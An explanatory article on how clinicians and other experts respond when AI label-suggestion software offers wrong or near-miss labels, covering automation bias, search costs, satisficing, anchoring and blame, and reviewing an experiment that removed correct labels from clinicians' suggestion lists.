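# How experts respond to poor AI label suggestions when no better option is offered

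## What counts as a poor label suggestion, and as having no alternative

Many specialists now use software that suggests a label for a case, such as a diagnosis, billing code or risk score, and lets them accept, change or reject it. For example, a clinician turning a hospital note into structured data may come across the word "echo", which the doctor who wrote the note used to mean an echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination of the heart. The software's short list of labels includes "ultrasonography" but not "echocardiogram". In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) saw clinicians settle for "ultrasonography" in this situation.

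The label is technically correct, since an echocardiogram is a kind of ultrasound, but a later search for patients with heart scans will miss this one. Nobody can tell from the data whether the clinician overlooked the difference or noticed it and accepted the label anyway. Most studies of experts and machine advice count only whether the wrong label ended up in the record, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

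### Labels, lists and reference answers

A label vocabulary is the full set of labels that a task allows. For clinical notes it is often SNOMED Clinical Terms, a medical vocabulary with more than 400,000 concepts, many of which differ only slightly. Nobody can scan that many, so the software narrows them down. A label suggestion is a category, code, diagnosis or score that a machine proposes and a person may accept, change or reject. A suggestion list offers several at once, so the person has to choose among them. The system that Levy and colleagues built displayed ten whenever the user highlighted a stretch of text. A pre-filled label is already in the record and the person only has to confirm it, which took one click in the same system.

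To call a suggestion poor, researchers need a reference answer (often called a "gold standard"), which is the label or labels they treat as correct. This is hard to establish in a large vocabulary, because some phrases have several equally good labels and others have only an approximate label or none. For example, "sputum" and "sputum culture" can be equally good labels for one phrase. Levy and colleagues therefore accepted any of several reference labels and excluded phrases whose reference label was ambiguous. They also reviewed labels missing from their reference set, without knowing who had chosen them, and added the correct ones. With a cruder reference set, defensible choices would have counted as errors.

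Some poor suggestions are easier to spot than others. If a note uses "dc" to mean stopping a drug and the machine suggests "Doctor of Chiropractic", any clinician who reads the label will see the problem. "Ultrasonography" for "echo" is a near-miss label, a wrong label close in meaning to the right one, and is much easier to accept without noticing the error. If the vocabulary has no better label, the closest one may be the best answer, in which case an expert who accepts it has made no mistake.

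### Three meanings of "no alternative"

In the echo case, the right label is missing from the list, but a search would find it. Strictly speaking, the clinician does have an alternative, but it requires a query and some reading, and ten options that are easier to choose are already on the screen.

A closed list is a stricter constraint because the system accepts only the answers it displays. Older text annotation tools usually had fewer than 30 to 40 labels and could show all of them at once. If the right label is missing, the expert can pick the nearest one or, if the software allows it, leave the item blank or flag it. Levy and colleagues let users mark that no concept matched or that the match was ambiguous. Without an option like this, an expert who notices the problem cannot record it.

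Closed lists with two answers need separate treatment, because there the constraint disappears. In a yes-or-no task, an expert who rejects a wrong "yes" has thereby given the right answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow machine advice when they should, and observed that researchers have mostly developed the measures on tasks of this accept-or-reject kind. A participant in such a task always has the better option one click away. (In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were also laypeople or crowd workers, which is another reason for care in applying the results to experts.)

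Sometimes the expert may enter any label but cannot check the suggestion, for lack of a colleague, a second test or time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gave pathology experts a 10-second countdown on half of their images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of automated screening for diabetic eye disease in 900 people, in which no specialist read the images again at the point of care. The difficulty in such cases is knowing the right label. The clinician coding "echo" knows the right word and only has to find it, whereas a pathologist with ten seconds may distrust the machine's figure and have no better one.

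These conditions can combine. A coder with a closed list and a long queue faces two of them at once.

### Three responses that leave the same trace

Suppose the final record is wrong. The expert may have done any of the following:

- missed the error, taking "ultrasonography" for the right label;
- noticed the error and accepted the label anyway;
- noticed the error, rejected the suggestion and entered another poor label, for instance by marking "no match" when the vocabulary does contain "echocardiogram".

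A study that scores only the accuracy of the final label does not distinguish between the three cases. A study that counts only acceptances of the machine's label treats the "no match" entry as a success. That entry is an override, a recorded decision to depart from the machine's output, but it does not improve the record. The remedies also differ. A warning might help an expert who missed the error, but it would do little for one who saw the error and did not have time to search.

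The field's standard terms do not distinguish these responses. Automation bias is the tendency to give machine output more weight than its reliability warrants, and researchers usually divide its effects into omission errors (failing to act because the machine did not prompt it) and commission errors (following wrong machine advice). Rosbach and colleagues describe a commission error as adopting incorrect output without critical evaluation, which suggests that the expert never checked it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, defines it instead as a clinician following incorrect advice despite possessing contradictory information, which leaves open whether the clinician had worked out what that information meant. It is safer to use the term for any mistake made by following wrong advice, whatever the expert was thinking.

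### What a study must record

Think-aloud sessions come closest to showing whether someone noticed that a suggestion was poor. Levy and colleagues had each clinician think aloud on a video call while working through the first note of each stage, then do two more alone with the screen recorded. People thinking aloud may voice doubts that never appear in the record, but those who say nothing may still have noticed a problem, and people may work more carefully when observed.

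Search logs are easier to collect and cover every case. If a clinician types "echocardiogram", looks at the results and goes back to "ultrasonography", they had at least some doubt about the list. If they never search, they may have missed the error or decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Logs therefore give a rough minimum for how often experts noticed the error.

A third record is the expert's own answer, taken before the advice appears. The procedure comes from research on human advisers, in which a person decides, hears the advice, then decides again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a version of it. The main reason, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, is that without a first answer, nobody can tell whether the advice led a person to abandon a correct judgement or the person would have been wrong alone,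 and the two are ethically very different. The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own prior prediction. But when the first answer matches the advice, the final answer carries no information about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

An expert's first answer doesn't show why they later changed it. If a clinician writes "echocardiogram" and then accepts "ultrasonography", the researcher knows that the clinician had the right answer available, but can't tell from the two answers whether the clinician was persuaded or gave up. Some changes may also reflect the ordinary inconsistency of a person who judges the same image twice, as in the study by Rosbach and colleagues, who collected the unaided answers two weeks before the aided ones.

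Where nobody recorded a first answer, researchers can use an unaided baseline, meaning how the same or similar people perform on the same cases without the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes one way to do this. Suppose 60% of an unaided group disagree with the machine's label on a case, but only 45% of the group that saw the advice do. Disagreement is lower by 15 points out of a possible 60, which gives an acceptance rate of 25% for that case. The researchers average these rates over cases, separately for right and wrong advice. Because the result describes a group, it cannot identify which individuals changed their answer or which of them saw the error.

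### The measures

A harmful reversal occurs when a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing machine advice. Older papers call this a negative consultation. It is a stricter measure than a fall in accuracy, which combines good and bad changes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that recorded answers before and after the feedback, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points on the images that the AI got wrong. We can't tell from that net figure alone how many readers switched in each direction.

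For numerical answers there is the weight of advice, a common measure of anchoring (the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgement). With *I* for the initial estimate, *A* for the advice and *F* for the final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it in full. A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees a machine estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the reference value, because a common DNA test needs that share of tumour cells. If the reference value is 20%, the pathologist's change is a harmful reversal, because it makes a correct estimate incorrect. A move from 30% to 40% on advice of 50% has the same weight, but the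 estimate stays above the threshold, so whether it counts as correct does not change.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It can also give values below 0 or above 1, which researchers often clip. One variant keeps the value between 0 and 1 by dividing the absolute change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice, but it loses the direction of the change. If the pathologist reacts against the 40% and drops from 20% to 10%, the original formula gives −0.5 and the variant gives 0.25, as though they had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. Neither version works for codes, because there is no halfway point between "echocardiogram" and "ultrasonography".

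For labels, researchers count switches instead. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two shares, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes them out as formulas. In words:

- Good advice adopted: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the machine right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer. (The technical name is relative AI reliance.)
- Bad advice resisted: of the cases in which the person was first right and the machine wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. (Relative self-reliance.)

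Both shares leave out cases in which neither the person nor the machine was right. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases on purpose, reasoning that a correct final answer would then owe little to reliance on either party. That is reasonable for their question, but when suggestions are poor, it leaves out the expert who distrusts the machine's label without knowing the right one.

### One set of answers, several error rates

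The harm rate depends heavily on the denominator. In an invented example, an expert handles 100 cases and the machine suggests a wrong label in 15. The expert's first answer was right in 10 of those 15, and in 4 of the 10 the expert switches to the machine's wrong label. The harm rate is 4% of all cases, but 40% of the 10 cases at risk, where a harmful reversal was possible. The share of bad advice resisted, measured over the same 10 cases, is 60%.

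Calculating the other rates in use requires two more assumptions. The first is that in the remaining 5 machine errors, the expert initially chooses the same wrong label as the machine and keeps it. The second is that the expert's first answer is wrong in 20 of the 85 cases that the machine got right. The expert and the machine then initially disagree in 30 cases.

| Numerator | Denominator | Rate | Where this way of counting appears |
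|---|---|---|---|
| 4 harmful reversals | all 100 cases | 4% | Rosbach and colleagues |
| 4 harmful reversals | 30 first disagreements | 13% | the over-reliance formula in Raees and Papangelis |
| 4 harmful reversals | 10 cases at risk | 40% | the complement of bad advice resisted, in Schemmer and colleagues |
| 9 wrong machine labels in the final record | 15 machine errors | 60% | studies that record no first answer |

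All four rates are correct. The 4% is useful to a hospital that wants to know how many records the machine currently spoils, but it depends heavily on how often the machine errs. If the machine made 3 errors instead of 15, the rate would drop below 1%, even if the expert gave way just as readily. The 40% describes how the expert behaves when the advice is bad, so it is the better figure for comparing experts or interfaces. The 60% includes five errors the expert would have made alone.

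Published rates also depend on which assessments are counted. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7%, from 38 harmful reversals in 560 assessments, but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and no such reversal was possible. The same 38 reversals make up 57% of the 67 occasions on which experts abandoned their first answer for the AI's side of the threshold.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the choice of denominator even reverses the apparent result. The advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. But as a share of the trials of each kind, participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They were somewhat better than chance at picking out the bad suggestions, but still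 followed about 61% of them.

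## Why an expert might accept a label they can see is wrong

A clinician who knows that "echo" means an echocardiogram may still pick "ultrasonography" because finding the right label isn't worth the effort. That can be a reasonable decision. But the AI's suggestion may instead have biased the clinician's judgement, or the clinician may have looked too briefly to notice the error. Some experts may also accept a bad label to protect themselves, if they would be blamed more for a wrong override than for a wrong acceptance.

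### The cost of searching

Economists treat the decision to keep looking as a comparison between the cost of another look and what it is likely to bring. Herbert Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, described an influential version by George Stigler, who applied it to buying a second-hand car. For a missing label, the rule is:

$$\text{search if } p \times g > c$$

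Here *p* is the chance that a search will turn up the right label, *g* is how much better that label would be than the near-miss label on the screen, and *c* is the time and effort the search takes. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, clinicians took a median of 2 seconds to label a phrase when the list contained a correct label and 10 seconds when it didn't. Eight extra seconds is not long for one phrase, but a single note can contain more than a hundred phrases that need labels.

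The list also affects *p*. If it almost always shows the right label when the vocabulary has one, then not seeing the label is evidence that the vocabulary lacks it and that a search would fail.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. An expert starts out 90% sure that the vocabulary contains the right label, and the list normally shows a share *s* of the labels that exist. If the label isn't on the list, Bayes' rule gives the expert's new belief that it exists:

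$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not listed}) = \frac{0.9\,(1-s)}{0.9\,(1-s) + 0.1}$$

The numerator is the chance that the label exists but is missing from the list. The denominator adds the 10% chance that no such label exists. Suppose also that the right label is worth 1, a near-miss label is worth 0.5, searching subtracts 0.15, and a search always finds the label if it exists. Replacing a near-miss with the right label gains 0.5, so searching is worthwhile only if the expert thinks the chance that the label exists is above 30%.

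| | List shows 80% of existing labels | List shows 97% of existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the right label exists, once it is missing from the list | 64% | 21% |
| Expected gain from a search | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Cost of a search | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best choice for the expert | search | settle for the near-miss label |
| Searches per 1,000 phrases | 280 | 0 |
| Right labels in the record, per 1,000 phrases | 900 | 873 |

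The best choice switches from searching to settling when the list shows about 95% of existing labels. The expert searches 280 times with the weaker list and finds every label that exists, but never searches with the better list, so 27 phrases get a near-miss label although the vocabulary has the right one. A better machine can therefore make settling more reasonable and leave the record slightly worse. By the expert's own valuation, settling is still the better choice, because recovering those 27 labels would take 127 searches, and the effort of about 19 units would exceed the gain of 13.5.

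The result depends on how well the expert knows the vocabulary. Suppose the list shows the right label 97% of the time when one exists. An expert who starts out 99% sure that the label exists is still 75% sure after the list fails to show it, and should search. In this model, knowing which codes exist helps keep wrong labels out of the record in a way that medical knowledge alone does not. Consistent with this, the clinicians whom Levy and colleagues studied searched less often when they expected the list to contain the right label, and some assumed that no match existed.

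### Satisficing

To apply the cost rule, an expert has to estimate how often the list fails, what a better label is worth and how long a search will take. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that people generally don't know such things and instead take the first option that meets their aspiration level, the standard they have for what is good enough. He later called this satisficing.

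In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches this price, even though someone might have paid $25,000 later. In principle, the seller could calculate the best price to hold out for each day, which equals what they could expect to get by waiting. But this would require almost complete information about future offers. Simon suggested that real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

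In the echo case, the clinician might read down the list with a rough standard in mind, such as "the right sort of scan", and stop at "ultrasonography" because it meets that standard, even if "echocardiogram" were further down. The order of the list therefore matters. Stopping at the first option that is good enough saves a lot of work in large problems. In two middle-game chess positions, Simon reduced the lines of play he had to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100 by looking for a good move instead of the best one.

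If nothing on the list is good enough, a person can either consider more options or lower their standard. Simon associated persistence with considering more options, so a persistent clinician would open the search box, while a less persistent one would lower their standard enough to accept "ultrasonography". This account fits a noticed error quite well, because the clinician knows the label fails their original standard.

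Simon's theory is harder to test than the cost rule. He proposed that standards rise when good options are easy to find, so a clinician used to excellent lists should become pickier and reject "ultrasonography". But he also proposed that people consider fewer options in that situation, so the same clinician should search less. Without a measure of the clinician's standard, almost any result could fit the theory.

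With experience, the two accounts may also come to predict the same choices. Simon acknowledged in his Nobel lecture that, in the long run, satisficing with adjustable standards might lead to the same choices as weighing the effort of searching against its likely benefit. If so, the difference should be easiest to see after a change, such as an update that improves the list. An expert who weighs effort against benefit would search less as soon as they learned of the improvement, while a satisficer would do so only after working with the new list for a while.

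### Anchoring

Anchoring affects the expert's judgement itself, whereas in both accounts so far the expert judges the label correctly and then decides what to do about it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

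Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it too little. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a later paper, describes people as adjusting until they reach a plausible estimate, which resembles satisficing. Suppose a pathologist finds anything from 15% to 30% tumour cells plausible and the machine's estimate is 40%. The pathologist sees that 40% is too high, moves down and stops at 30%, so the machine has influenced the answer even though the pathologist noticed its error. (The paper's finding about insufficient adjustment concerns anchors that people came up with themselves, so it may not carry over to a number supplied by a machine.)

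The insufficient-adjustment explanation is harder to apply to codes, because they have no scale to adjust along. A displayed label could still make other labels harder to think of, but that would be a different mechanism and would need separate evidence.

Even with numbers, moving towards the machine's answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because a machine's estimate usually carries some information. Any pull towards the wheel of fortune was an error because the wheel carried no information about the United Nations. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give about 50% weight to advice that is well intentioned and independent of your own estimate, and that people on average give only about 30%. In a study they cite, general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave AI advice a weight of about 54%.

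Whether 54% is too much depends on how accurate the machine is. If the person's errors and the machine's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination is:

$$\text{best weight on the machine} = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Here $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the human's and the machine's errors. If they are equal, the best weight to give the machine's advice is 50%. If the machine's typical error is twice as large, the best weight is 20%, and a doctor who gives the advice 54% relies on it too much. A high weight of advice is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the study also measures how accurate the doctor and the machine are on their own.

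### Attention

An expert can also read a wrong label without paying enough attention to notice the problem. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which here means checking a machine too little. They concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A clinician who codes notes between patients is in this position, as is a coder already thinking about the next note.

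Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish wrong advice from missing advice. They studied both at the machine's first failure, after people had repeatedly seen it work correctly. The list in the echo case fails in both ways, since it offers "ultrasonography" and omits "echocardiogram". A clinician may notice that "ultrasonography" is imprecise without considering what the list has left out.

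Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found automation bias in people who had only one task. The difficulty of checking the machine's output may be part of the reason. Suppose a machine pre-fills labels and gets 3% of them wrong, with each error again losing 0.5. Checking a label then gains at most 0.015 on average, a tenth of the amount deducted for the effort of a search in the earlier example. An expert who only glances at each label may be dividing their attention sensibly, although some wrong labels will get through.

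### Unequal blame

An expert who could immediately enter the right label may still accept the machine's wrong one to avoid blame. If they override the machine and turn out to be wrong, a supervisor may ask why they ignored a system that had the right answer, whereas if they accept a wrong label, they can blame the machine.

Let *q* be the expert's confidence that their own label is right and the machine's is wrong, and assume that one of the two is right. Let $B_o$ be the blame for a wrong override and $B_a$ the blame for a wrong acceptance. An expert who only wants to avoid blame overrides the machine if:

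$$q > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_a}$$

If wrongly overriding the machine's label and wrongly accepting it bring equal blame, the expert overrides when they are more than 50% sure the label is wrong. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, they have to be more than 80% sure, so an expert who is 75% sure still accepts the label, even with a faster search tool.

A hospital could also punish clinicians more for wrongly accepting a label than for wrongly overriding one, which would encourage needless overrides. Clinicians may not know which mistake carries the heavier penalty, since the law on liability for errors caused by machines is unresolved, as Rosbach and colleagues note.

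Experts may also accept a wrong label because their employer tells them to, even without any threat of blame. Simon described employees as willing to let an employer direct what they do when they are fairly indifferent between the options. If a manager tells coders to use the suggested labels, a coder who cares little about the difference between "ultrasonography" and "echocardiogram" may do so.

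### Whether acceptance is a bias

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman called mental shortcuts "highly economical and usually effective" but also said they lead to predictable errors. To show that a shortcut is a mistake overall, a researcher has to weigh the errors it causes against the effort it saves.

A clinician who accepts "ultrasonography" to save time, knowing it is a poor label, isn't showing automation bias, because they haven't overrated the label. Overrating the list, however, would be automation bias. If the list shows 80% of existing labels and the clinician believes it shows 97%, then in the earlier example they will accept the poor label even though, by their own valuation, searching for a better one would be worthwhile. Researchers could detect this bias by asking experts how often the list contains the right label and comparing their answers with the true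 figure.

When the expert's beliefs are accurate, the dispute is mostly about whose goals count. Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it suits given goals under given constraints, so a choice can be rational for one person's goals but not for another's. Suppose a near-miss label does twice as much damage to the researchers who later use the data as to the clinician, so that finding the right label is worth 1 to the researchers and 0.5 to the clinician. If the right label has a 21% chance of existing, the expected benefit of a search is 0.21 for the researchers and 0.11 for the clinician. With a search burden of 0.15, the clinician has good reason to accept the near-miss label even though the researchers have good reason to want a search. The same conflict arises whenever the chance is between 15% and 30%.

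Simon's work also suggests why an organisation might fail to resolve the conflict. In the 1930s, he studied two public bodies in Milwaukee that ran playgrounds together. They agreed on their aims but kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much each contributed to the shared aims, so each side judged spending by a narrower goal. Managers of medical coders face a similar problem. They can easily count how many notes a coder finishes in an hour, but it is hard to measure how much one more correctly labelled heart scan is worth to a future study.

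The harm also depends on whether the errors are alike. Twenty-seven near-miss labels scattered across many kinds of procedure may make little difference to any one study. But if all 27 are echocardiograms labelled "ultrasonography", a study of heart scans loses 27 patients, and a model trained on the data may learn to repeat the mistake.

The stakes can be much more unequal when a label decides a patient's treatment, since the clinician saves a few minutes by accepting a wrong label and the patient bears the consequences. Most people would say a clinician's goals should include the patient's health, so accepting the label can be bad practice even when it is rational given the clinician's workload. But calling this choice a bias can lead to the wrong remedy, such as a warning about over-trust when the clinician needs a faster search tool.

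### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies something about what the expert thinks of the label and about which changes to the task should help.

| Explanation | What the expert thinks of the label | Change that should reduce acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost | It is wrong, but a search probably won't pay | Make searching faster, or confirm that the right label exists |
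| Satisficing | It is good enough | Set a stricter standard, or move the right label up the list |
| Anchoring | It is closer to the truth than it really is | Ask for the expert's own answer before showing the suggestion |
| Attention | It looks fine, or the expert barely considers it | Remove competing tasks |
| Unequal blame | It is probably wrong, but safer to accept | Treat wrong acceptances and wrong overrides alike |

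Some of these tests need controls. Under the cost rule, telling experts that the right label exists should make them search more, but it might also prompt inattentive experts to look again. A researcher could give a second group only a reminder to take care. If the notice about the label has a larger effect than the reminder, experts' beliefs about the vocabulary probably matter.

Experts might accept a wrong label to avoid the effort of searching for a better one, or because they aren't paying close attention. Both explanations predict less searching after a long run of good lists, so that pattern can't distinguish them. Response times may help. An expert who accepts a wrong label as quickly as a right one probably didn't notice the error, whereas a long pause before accepting suggests doubt. The researcher can also show the phrase again later, without the list or a time limit, and ask for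 the best label. A clinician who settled to avoid searching should say "echocardiogram" immediately. An inattentive clinician might also get it right this time, so the researcher would need to ask whether they noticed the problem at first, and some people will misremember.

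## An experiment that removed the right label from clinicians' suggestions

In the echo case, clinicians settled for "ultrasonography" after Levy and colleagues deliberately removed "echocardiogram" from the list for their experiment. The researchers wanted to know whether people would realise that a list lacked the right label and look for it elsewhere. They removed some correct labels from one group's suggestions and compared that group with people who saw the full list or no list. In a second stage, they filled in labels ahead of time, some of them wrong, and recorded which ones people changed.

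The question came from earlier work by the same research group. In *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction*, Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) had two annotators label hospital notes with software that suggested labels. The researchers expected suggestions to help, because tired annotators sometimes skipped a phrase they had already labelled elsewhere in the same note, but warned that suggestions might also bias the data.

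### The task and the software

Participants highlighted each medical phrase they found in a note, such as the name of a test, drug or symptom, and chose a label for it from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The main measure, total recall, is the share of phrases in the reference set that a participant both highlighted and labelled correctly, so overlooked phrases and wrong labels both lower it.

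The participant could choose one or more of the ten suggested labels, search for another, or mark "no match". They could also open a label's official definition or narrow the list to one of 11 types of concept, such as procedures.

The software suggested labels by matching text. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it first looked for concepts whose name or synonym was identical to the highlighted phrase. It then added concepts that shared words with the phrase, ignoring word endings. If several matched equally well, it put the ones with the most synonyms first, as a rough guide to how common they were. It did not use the rest of the sentence, so it could not tell which meaning of an abbreviation the doctor intended.

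More advanced programs also struggle with this. Agrawal and colleagues examined the ten best systems from a 2019 competition in labelling clinical phrases. The top system got 85% of all phrases right, but no system got more than 7% right on the 114 phrases whose wording usually means something else. For example, "pt" meant prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) in 15 of its 17 appearances in the training notes, but the other two meant physical therapy and a pulse at the ankle. Because the systems fail on a recognisable kind of phrase, a clinician can learn when to distrust them.

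### Who took part and what they saw

Levy and colleagues call their 18 participants clinicians, but only four had graduated from medical school. Eight were third-year students and six were in their fourth year. All had experience with American clinical notes, so they probably knew what an echocardiogram was, but a professional coder would have a better idea of which labels the vocabulary contains.

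The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. Five people saw no suggestions and had to search for every label, six saw the full list and seven saw an altered list. (The groups were unequal because some participants' schedules changed.)

The altered list lacked the correct label for 25% of the "nontrivial" phrases, those that did not exactly match a name or synonym in the vocabulary. The researchers removed a label only if a better search query would find it, and they removed it every time the term came up. The full list contained a correct label for 83% of phrases and the altered list for 73%. The reference set had 335 phrases, which implies that each person in the altered group saw about 34 whose correct label the researchers had removed.

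All participants had half an hour of instruction and then practised on eight short passages, comparing their labels with the reference answers after each one. They practised with the version of the list they would use later, and it failed about as often on the practice passages as on the real notes, so the altered group had some chance to learn how unreliable their list was. Everyone then labelled three sections of notes from an intensive-care database.

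The instructions came from Agrawal and colleagues. Under these rules, if the vocabulary has no exact match, the annotator should record this and may add close approximations, such as "presentation" for "presents with". A participant who wrongly believed that the vocabulary lacked "echocardiogram" could therefore have followed the rules by marking "no match" and adding "ultrasonography", but not by entering "ultrasonography" alone.

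The reference answers came from the same project and are also imperfect. The two annotators agreed on at least one label for 82.6% of the phrases that both had highlighted. They often disagreed over tiny distinctions, such as "malabsorption" versus "malabsorption syndrome". They also saw suggestions while they worked, so their answers may favour labels that the software tends to list. Levy and colleagues later reviewed the reference set, which should have reduced this problem.

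### When people searched

The search logs show how often participants looked beyond the list:

| Group | Right label on both lists | Right label missing from both lists | Right label removed from the altered list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list (6 people) | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Altered list (7 people) | 17% | 82% | 73% |

Participants could generally tell when the list was inadequate, although nothing on the screen indicated whether it contained the right label. Both groups searched about five times as often when the software had failed on its own as when it had succeeded. When the list did contain a right label, they chose a listed label 96% of the time.

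Clinicians were less likely to search when the researchers had removed the right label. The altered group searched for 73% of these phrases, compared with 82% of the phrases on which the software had failed by itself. Levy and colleagues think this happened because participants expected the software to recognize these terms, an explanation that fits the search-cost model.

Another possible explanation is that participants searched less because the best remaining label was better, whether or not they believed the list was complete. The software had found the right label for these phrases before the researchers deleted it, so its other suggestions were probably close in meaning, as "ultrasonography" is to "echocardiogram". When the software missed the right label by itself, all its suggestions may have been poor. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same leftover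 labels but telling only half the participants that the list is usually complete.

The difference between 73% and 82% also comes from only seven people. It was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the researchers used a test for comparing separate groups, and the same seven people produced both rates.

### What the missing labels cost

The effect on accuracy was much larger. On the phrases with removed labels, the altered group's average total recall was 53%, compared with 76% for the other two groups. One of those two groups had no suggestions, so the altered list was worse than having no list.

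Skipped searches could account for most of this loss. Suppose that participants who searched did as well as the unaided group and that those who didn't search always got the label wrong. Expected recall would then be:

$$0.73 \times 0.76 \approx 0.55$$

That is close to the observed 53%. The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the participants' expectations mattered. If the altered group had searched as often as it did when the software failed by itself, expected recall would have been 0.82 × 0.76, or 62%. So about 14 of the 23 points would have been lost even at the higher search rate. The drop in searching from 82% to 73% accounts for another 7, and the remaining 2 are unexplained. If this is right, misplaced confidence in the list reduced recall less than the ordinary tendency to skip some searches whenever a list is on the screen.

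The calculation is less accurate for phrases that the software couldn't handle in the first place. Unaided participants had a median recall of 52% on these, so an 82% search rate predicts a median of about 43% for the altered group. The group's median was 48%. Perhaps people skipped searches mainly for phrases on which a search would have failed anyway.

On these difficult phrases, a poor list seems to have done little harm. Median recall was 52% with no list, 49% with the full list and 48% with the altered list. The differences were not statistically significant, but a modest loss could easily go undetected in groups this small. Skipping a search does little harm if the search would often have failed. By contrast, the researchers removed labels only when a search could find them, which made skipping a search unusually harmful.

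A hospital that checked only average accuracy could miss the harm from the removed labels. Across all phrases, median recall was 76% both for the group with altered suggestions and for the group with no suggestions. It was 80% with the full list, but the improvement over no list was not statistically significant. A loss of 23 points on a tenth of the phrases lowers overall recall by only about 2 points, which small gains elsewhere can offset.

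Suggestions also saved time. The median time to label a phrase was 3 seconds in both groups that saw a list of suggestions and 6 seconds in the group that saw none. People with the full list labelled an average of 375 phrases, compared with 337 for people without suggestions. This fits the earlier idea that suggestions reduce fatigue.

### How many errors people noticed

The search logs are only a rough measure of how often participants noticed an error. Participants searched for 73% of the altered phrases, but they also searched for about 16% of phrases when the right label was shown, so some searches probably don't reflect a noticed error.

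In the other 27% of cases, participants didn't search. Some recorded that the vocabulary had no match, as one did for "diastolic CHF", a form of heart failure. The altered group recorded no match for an average of 6% of the altered phrases.

On at least a fifth of the altered phrases, then, someone neither searched nor marked "no match", and so most likely settled for a label on the list. Levy and colleagues infer that people accepted labels they might not have accepted otherwise. This is plausible for "echo", because a medical student would know the more precise word, but the search rates aren't enough to confirm it.

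In the survey, only one participant raised the possibility of bias, writing that suggested labels "can institute bias due to availability". That participant had the highest label accuracy on the difficult phrases. The researchers suggest that awareness of the bias may help people resist it, but one case is weak evidence, since an unusually careful person might be both more accurate and more likely to mention bias.

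### Labels already filled in

In the second stage, participants labelled three more notes, in which the software had already highlighted many phrases and entered a label for each. They could change or delete these labels, and they still had the ten suggestions and the search bar.

The researchers assigned everyone to new groups. Three people had no pre-filled labels, four had ordinary pre-filled labels, five had ordinary labels plus a flag showing the software's confidence in each one, and five had ordinary labels plus some highlights on text that should not have had a label. These groups total 17 people, although Levy and colleagues write that all 18 took part.

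The software filled in a label whenever the text exactly matched a name or synonym in the vocabulary. This covered 76% of the 449 phrases in the reference set, or about 340, and 85% of these labels were correct. Each participant with pre-filled labels therefore had to deal with about 50 wrong ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share of correct labels as 81%, which would mean about 65 wrong ones.)

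Participants accepted more than 99% of the correct labels. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels (about 9 out of 50) without changing them. Most people accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but the full range was 8% to 58%.

These results are fairly encouraging because participants changed or removed most of the wrong labels. They may not always have chosen a correct replacement, though. The 17% may also include mistakes that the pre-filling didn't cause. The same software supplied the list of ten, so a person without pre-filled labels might sometimes have picked the same wrong label from it.

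Being good at the task may not protect people from accepting bad labels. The participant who accepted the fewest (8%) had below-average recall for their group in the first stage, while the one who accepted the most (58%) had above-average accuracy. Some participants also misjudged the software. One estimated that 95% of the pre-filled labels were correct, despite having accepted only about 80%.

### Confidence flags that people ignored

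The software marked about two-thirds of its labels with a star for high confidence, and 90% of these were correct. It marked the rest with a red exclamation mark for low confidence, and only 70% of these were correct. These flags should have been useful, because about 60% of the wrong labels were in the low-confidence third, and someone who checked only those labels would have come across most of the errors.

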